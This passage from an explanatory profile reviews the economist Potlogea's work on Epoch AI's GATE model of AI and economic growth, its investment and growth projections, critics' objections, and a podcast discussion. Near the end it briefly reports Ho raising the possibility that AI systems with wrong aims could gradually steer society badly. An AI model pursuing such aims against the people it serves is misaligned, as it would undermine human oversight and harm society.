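The reviewers disagree about the exposition, the part of the paper for which Potlogea receives the most explicit credit. Golub found it "often convoluted", with long sentences and many redundancies, and wanted a simple version of the model near the start. Greenblatt, who has little background in the relevant economics, thought it was reasonably clear. Golub seems to have read a draft, since a sentence he quotes is worded differently in the paper.

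Epoch does not appear to have released a second version of GATE. When it announced *GATE* in March 2025, it called the model a "first version" and promised a follow-up paper analysing the predictions in detail. In its report on its 2025 work, Epoch AI (2026) still listed calibrating GATE with real-world data and fine-tuning its equations as further work. In November 2026, the documentation still left a more realistic treatment of productivity to "future versions". There have been smaller changes. The highest plausible ceiling for software efficiency is 10⁸ in the paper but 10¹² in the documentation, and the abstract on IDEAS is worded slightly differently, so the authors may have revised the text since.

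## What does he say about AI and economic growth?

Potlogea's main public statement on AI and growth is the June 2025 essay he wrote with Anson Ho. They use GATE's simulations to argue that explosive growth is a real possibility but far from certain. The other source is the December 2025 podcast, on which Potlogea mostly asked Luis Garicano questions but sometimes argued a point of his own.

### Fast growth before full automation

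Potlogea and Ho expected GATE to produce explosive growth at some point despite the Baumol effect, which sceptics often cite, because the supply of AI labour can grow much faster than the supply of people. They were surprised by how early it happened. At the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating 50% to 70% of them.

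They then turned on all three add-ons. Investors gave equal odds to AI stopping at 30% of tasks and to AI eventually doing all of them, and the planner treated research spending as if only a tenth of it counted. Growth still reached 12% a year when 40% of tasks were automated, which Potlogea and Ho compare to the peak rates of East Asian economies in the twentieth century. Growth became explosive around full automation.

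Potlogea and his co-authors don't believe the model's timetable. With its default settings, GATE predicts that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, which they call "extremely unlikely". They draw only qualitative conclusions from the simulations, namely that bottlenecks hold back growth less than they had thought and that explosive growth could occur in a wider range of circumstances.

### The case for far more investment

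In the default simulation, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of gross world product. That is fifty times the $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure project. Potlogea and Ho explain that workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and that AI would capture much of this if it could do every task. Spending heavily to reach that point sooner could therefore pay off.

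The wage bill is a better guide to what investors could earn than to what society would gain. If a company replaces a worker with equally productive software, the wage goes to someone else but output stays the same. GATE's planner chooses investment solely to maximize the value of consumption, so the enormous investment in the model depends on how much extra output AI would make possible.

Potlogea and Ho ask why nobody is investing on this scale. One possible reason is that AI companies can't capture all the benefits of their research, but the GATE add-on that accounts for this barely changed the model's predicted investment for 2025. Adding investor uncertainty lowered the prediction to about 15% of gross world product, still far above the real figure. They suggest that investors may also fear regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, doubt that physical work will be cheap to automate, or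 follow the crowd. Or investors may have noticed something important that GATE gets wrong. Potlogea and Ho can't identify the main cause, but they think the simulations are at least some evidence that the world is investing too little.

### Comparison with actual investment and growth

Actual investment is much lower but has risen quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, American spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. American GDP is a little over $30 trillion, so this is more than $400 billion at an annual rate. Even if the rest of the world spent the same amount, the total would be less than a twentieth of GATE's $25 trillion. Estevao (2026), in *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, cites official figures for a broader category, showing that American investment in all information-processing equipment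 and software was 16.5% higher in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier.

World growth has not risen sharply. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts it at 3.5% in 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to Kurtenbach's *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). AI investment is helping to offset the damage from high oil and gas prices. The IMF also modelled a case in which AI investment pays off unusually well. World GDP in that case would be only 0.6% above the main forecast by 2029, according to *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 中国证券报.

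Official statistics may miss some of AI's effect on growth. In August 2026 Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that American growth had been about 0.3 percentage points higher than reported, because the data leave out most of the income the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. This correction hardly narrows the gap between measured growth and GATE's projections.

GATE's errors on investment and growth are closely connected. The model's economy grows so fast partly because its planner spends so much on automation. In a rough calculation with GATE's formulas, growth depends heavily on the pace of automation. If AI goes from doing 10% of tasks to doing 30%, with unlimited AI labour on those tasks, displaced workers moving to other tasks and the stock of ordinary capital unchanged, output rises by about half. Growth averages more than 20% a year if this takes two years,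 but only about 4% if it takes ten. Even if capital grows in step with output, the ten-year figure stays below 7%.

So a low growth rate in 2027 wouldn't refute the claim that partial automation can greatly increase output. But the figures of 20% growth at 30% automation and 12% at 40% are much less reliable, because they depend on investment that isn't happening. The add-ons don't solve this, since the planner still invests far more than real investors do.

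If investors are holding back because they are too cautious or can't capture the benefits, Potlogea and Ho may be right that the world should invest more. If investors have instead correctly judged that robots will be expensive or that companies will adopt AI slowly, GATE is too optimistic about growth as well as investment. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge both possibilities, and their simulations can't distinguish between them.

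### Moderate confidence

Potlogea and Ho recommend optimism about AI's effect on growth, held with moderate confidence. They write that people at either extreme are "likely miscalibrated", such as those who see a chance below 1% or above 99% that growth of more than 30% a year will be possible by the end of the century. They single out the confident sceptics among economists, whose position they find "very difficult to rationalize".

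GATE can support this modest conclusion even if it is imperfect. Someone who gives the model even a 5% chance of being broadly right about this century should put the chance of explosive growth well above 1%, but could still think it very unlikely. Potlogea and Ho don't give a probability, and the simulations give no reason to prefer 70% over 10%.

Potlogea and Ho's argument is also weaker against a forecast for the next decade. According to the World Economic Forum's *AI-driven growth* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add 1.1% to American GDP over ten years, or about a tenth of a percentage point a year. He could be right, and explosive growth could still come later in the century. Potlogea and Ho don't say which step of his reasoning they think is wrong. They reply that they took a standard macroeconomic model, added the engineering of AI, chose settings from the available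 evidence and expert opinion, and usually found large accelerations.

Economists' views may have shifted since the essay. In July 2026 Acemoglu joined more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, in a call to prepare for AI's economic effects. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) describes their statement as warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Signing it doesn't commit Acemoglu to a higher growth forecast, and his comment was about redirecting AI to benefit workers. Other prominent economists remain doubtful. Also in July, Jucan reported in *Un economist premiat cu Nobel toarnă apă rece pe marea promisiune* (2026) that the Nobel laureate Christopher Pissarides did not expect AI to bring back rapid productivity growth in Western economies.

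### Objections from both sides

Potlogea and Ho accept that GATE leaves out the slow spread of technology through the economy, the robots needed for manual work, and market power. An AI company with few competitors might limit supply to keep prices high, so the digital workforce would grow more slowly than in the model. They say they have already tested several other bottlenecks and growth still accelerated. They also worry that adding bottlenecks until growth looks normal would force the model to produce the result they wanted. That concern is fair, but leaving out known bottlenecks also affects the result.

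Experience since the essay gives some support to the objection about slow adoption. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. In its 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans, one in five said AI now did work they had once given to a colleague or contractor. Yet there has been no comparable jump in world output, though the oil shock makes it hard to tell how much growth AI has added.

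Other critics think GATE is too cautious. Some AI researchers expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own algorithms without needing many more chips or a much richer economy. GATE can't represent this, because the model's whole economy would have to grow at an absurd rate, such as 1,000% a year, for algorithms to become hundreds of times more efficient within a year. In July 2026 Phil Trammell of Epoch gave a reason to doubt the fastest scenarios, arguing that even millions of automated researchers might make limited progress if their work is hard to divide up and recombine.

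Potlogea and Ho treat criticism from both sides as a reason to take GATE's results seriously, but such criticism is fairly weak evidence. The model could predict change that is too slow in software and too fast in factories, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin examined the model on their podcast soon after its release. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, they put the chance of world growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Benzell pointed out that such growth would have to include people who mine ore by hand or clean houses. He reckoned that remote jobs are only about a quarter of all work, so even if AI could do all of them tomorrow, there wouldn't be time to build machines for the rest.

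Potlogea and Ho also reject the 2027 figure, so the disagreement is mainly about how robust the general result is. When Benzell set the computation needed for full automation as high as GATE allowed, the model still showed growth of 10% in 2030. He thought a good model should allow for growth never taking off. Potlogea and Ho found that growth is fast under many different settings, but this is less impressive if GATE's settings exclude the slow outcomes that sceptics expect.

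Benzell also objected that GATE uses a single number for how easily any task can replace another, so it treats hedge trimming and bus driving like every other pair. He recommended choosing a value that implies strong bottlenecks, because a few essential tasks can hold up production even when most tasks are easy to replace. Potlogea and Ho report that growth usually still accelerates greatly with much stronger bottlenecks. However, a single number can't represent an economy in which most tasks are replaceable and a few are not.

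Two further criticisms affect the investment claim. GATE's planner never wastes money, whereas rival companies duplicate each other's training runs. Benzell suggested dividing the training figures by five to reflect five leading AI companies, though he admitted that this might delay automation by only a year. He also wanted users to be able to set the share of income that the economy saves. Automation would move income from workers to owners of capital, who may save a different share, and governments can change national saving by running deficits. The planner chooses the $25 trillion figure, so it depends heavily on how the model determines saving.

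Fradkin partly agreed with Potlogea and Ho. He guessed that companies' inability to capture the benefits of AI would reduce investment more than racing would increase it. Both hosts found GATE useful for helping technologists and economists understand each other's assumptions, though Benzell didn't yet consider it a practical planning tool.

### His conversation with Garicano

On Epoch AI's podcast, Potlogea distinguished sustained explosive growth from a temporary spurt, a distinction missing from the essay. He told Garicano they seemed to agree that sustained explosive growth was "perhaps not that plausible", and asked about a spurt of five or ten years. He said AI is already good at many things people do badly, so the highly productive part of the economy would start out fairly large. He didn't explain why the spurt would end, but the Baumol effect is a likely reason. As AI makes some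 services cheap, they account for a smaller share of spending, and slower sectors matter more to overall growth.

This is compatible with the essay, which doesn't say how long explosive growth would last. Even five years of 30% annual growth would make the world economy nearly four times as large. Garicano thought a spurt of growth was possible once AI could work without supervision, but he expected regulators, professional bodies and slow-moving organisations to delay it.

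Potlogea also raised the risk of a recession, asking whether people who fear for their jobs might stop spending if AI makes some services almost free. Garicano replied that people could be better off overall even while measured GDP fell and many workers struggled to find new jobs.

Potlogea pointed out a tension between reports that AI is reducing entry-level hiring and concerns that it erodes the value of expertise, which should help less skilled workers. Garicano answered that AI makes junior staff more productive until it can do their jobs alone. He worried that companies would then stop training beginners. Potlogea asked whether firms could take something like an ownership stake in the skills of people they train. Garicano doubted it, because workers who have given up part of their future earnings have less reason to work hard.

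Potlogea was more pessimistic than Acemoglu, who hopes that society can choose AI that assists workers over AI that replaces them. Potlogea suggested that advanced AI that doesn't replace workers "might not be on the menu", and Garicano agreed.

Garicano made the strongest criticism of European regulation, arguing that the EU's AI Act would deprive Europe of much of the productivity growth it needs. Potlogea suggested that American pressure might help. He said Europe's instinct is to stop many things that technology companies want to do, so perhaps the American government would "save us from ourselves". But he noted that the same pressure could make it harder for Europe to gain a larger share of AI's profits.

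Potlogea asked how those profits would be divided among infrastructure, AI labs and the businesses that put AI to use, but he didn't predict who would get them. Garicano expected hardware companies to do well and AI labs to face strong competition. He recommended that Europe let others pay for the expensive infrastructure and concentrate on applying AI. Potlogea was mainly concerned that this plan could lead to the same geopolitical disputes as Europe's earlier attempts to regulate large technology companies.

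He argued most forcefully about interest rates. Most economists expect AI to raise them, because faster growth increases the demand for investment. Potlogea thought there might be an equally strong case that AI will lower them. People who fear that their skills will lose value may save more, and may want to own shares in the companies that will dominate the economy. This would raise asset prices and lower returns. Garicano accepted that this was possible but agreed with most economists.

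Garicano also worried that Europe would face higher interest rates without the faster growth to pay for them. Potlogea replied that Europe lends more to the rest of the world than it borrows, so Europeans as a whole would earn more even if their governments paid more interest. Garicano called this "a great point", but said that most people in countries such as France and Spain own few financial assets and would see little of the gain.

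### AI risk

Potlogea has said very little in public about AI safety. In the essay, he and Ho write that the case for more investment must be weighed against AI's "negative externalities", meaning harms to people outside the transaction. They don't specify these harms or say how serious they expect them to be.

On the podcast, Potlogea said falling birth rates worried him "quite a lot". He noted that in some standard models of growth, the economy can't keep growing without a growing population, because new ideas depend on the number of researchers. He asked whether the many people in rich countries who think life is good enough that they can be cautious about AI were really on a "burning platform", with conditions likely to get worse without something like AI.

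This is a reasonable argument that caution about AI has a downside, but it leaves out how likely or severe the harms from AI might be. It was Ho who raised the possibility that AI systems with the wrong aims could gradually lead society in a bad direction.

Potlogea does not appear to have made any public statement about AI, on growth or safety, since that episode. Epoch AI lists ten pieces on the economics of AI from May to October 2026. Ho co-wrote three of them, and Potlogea wrote none.
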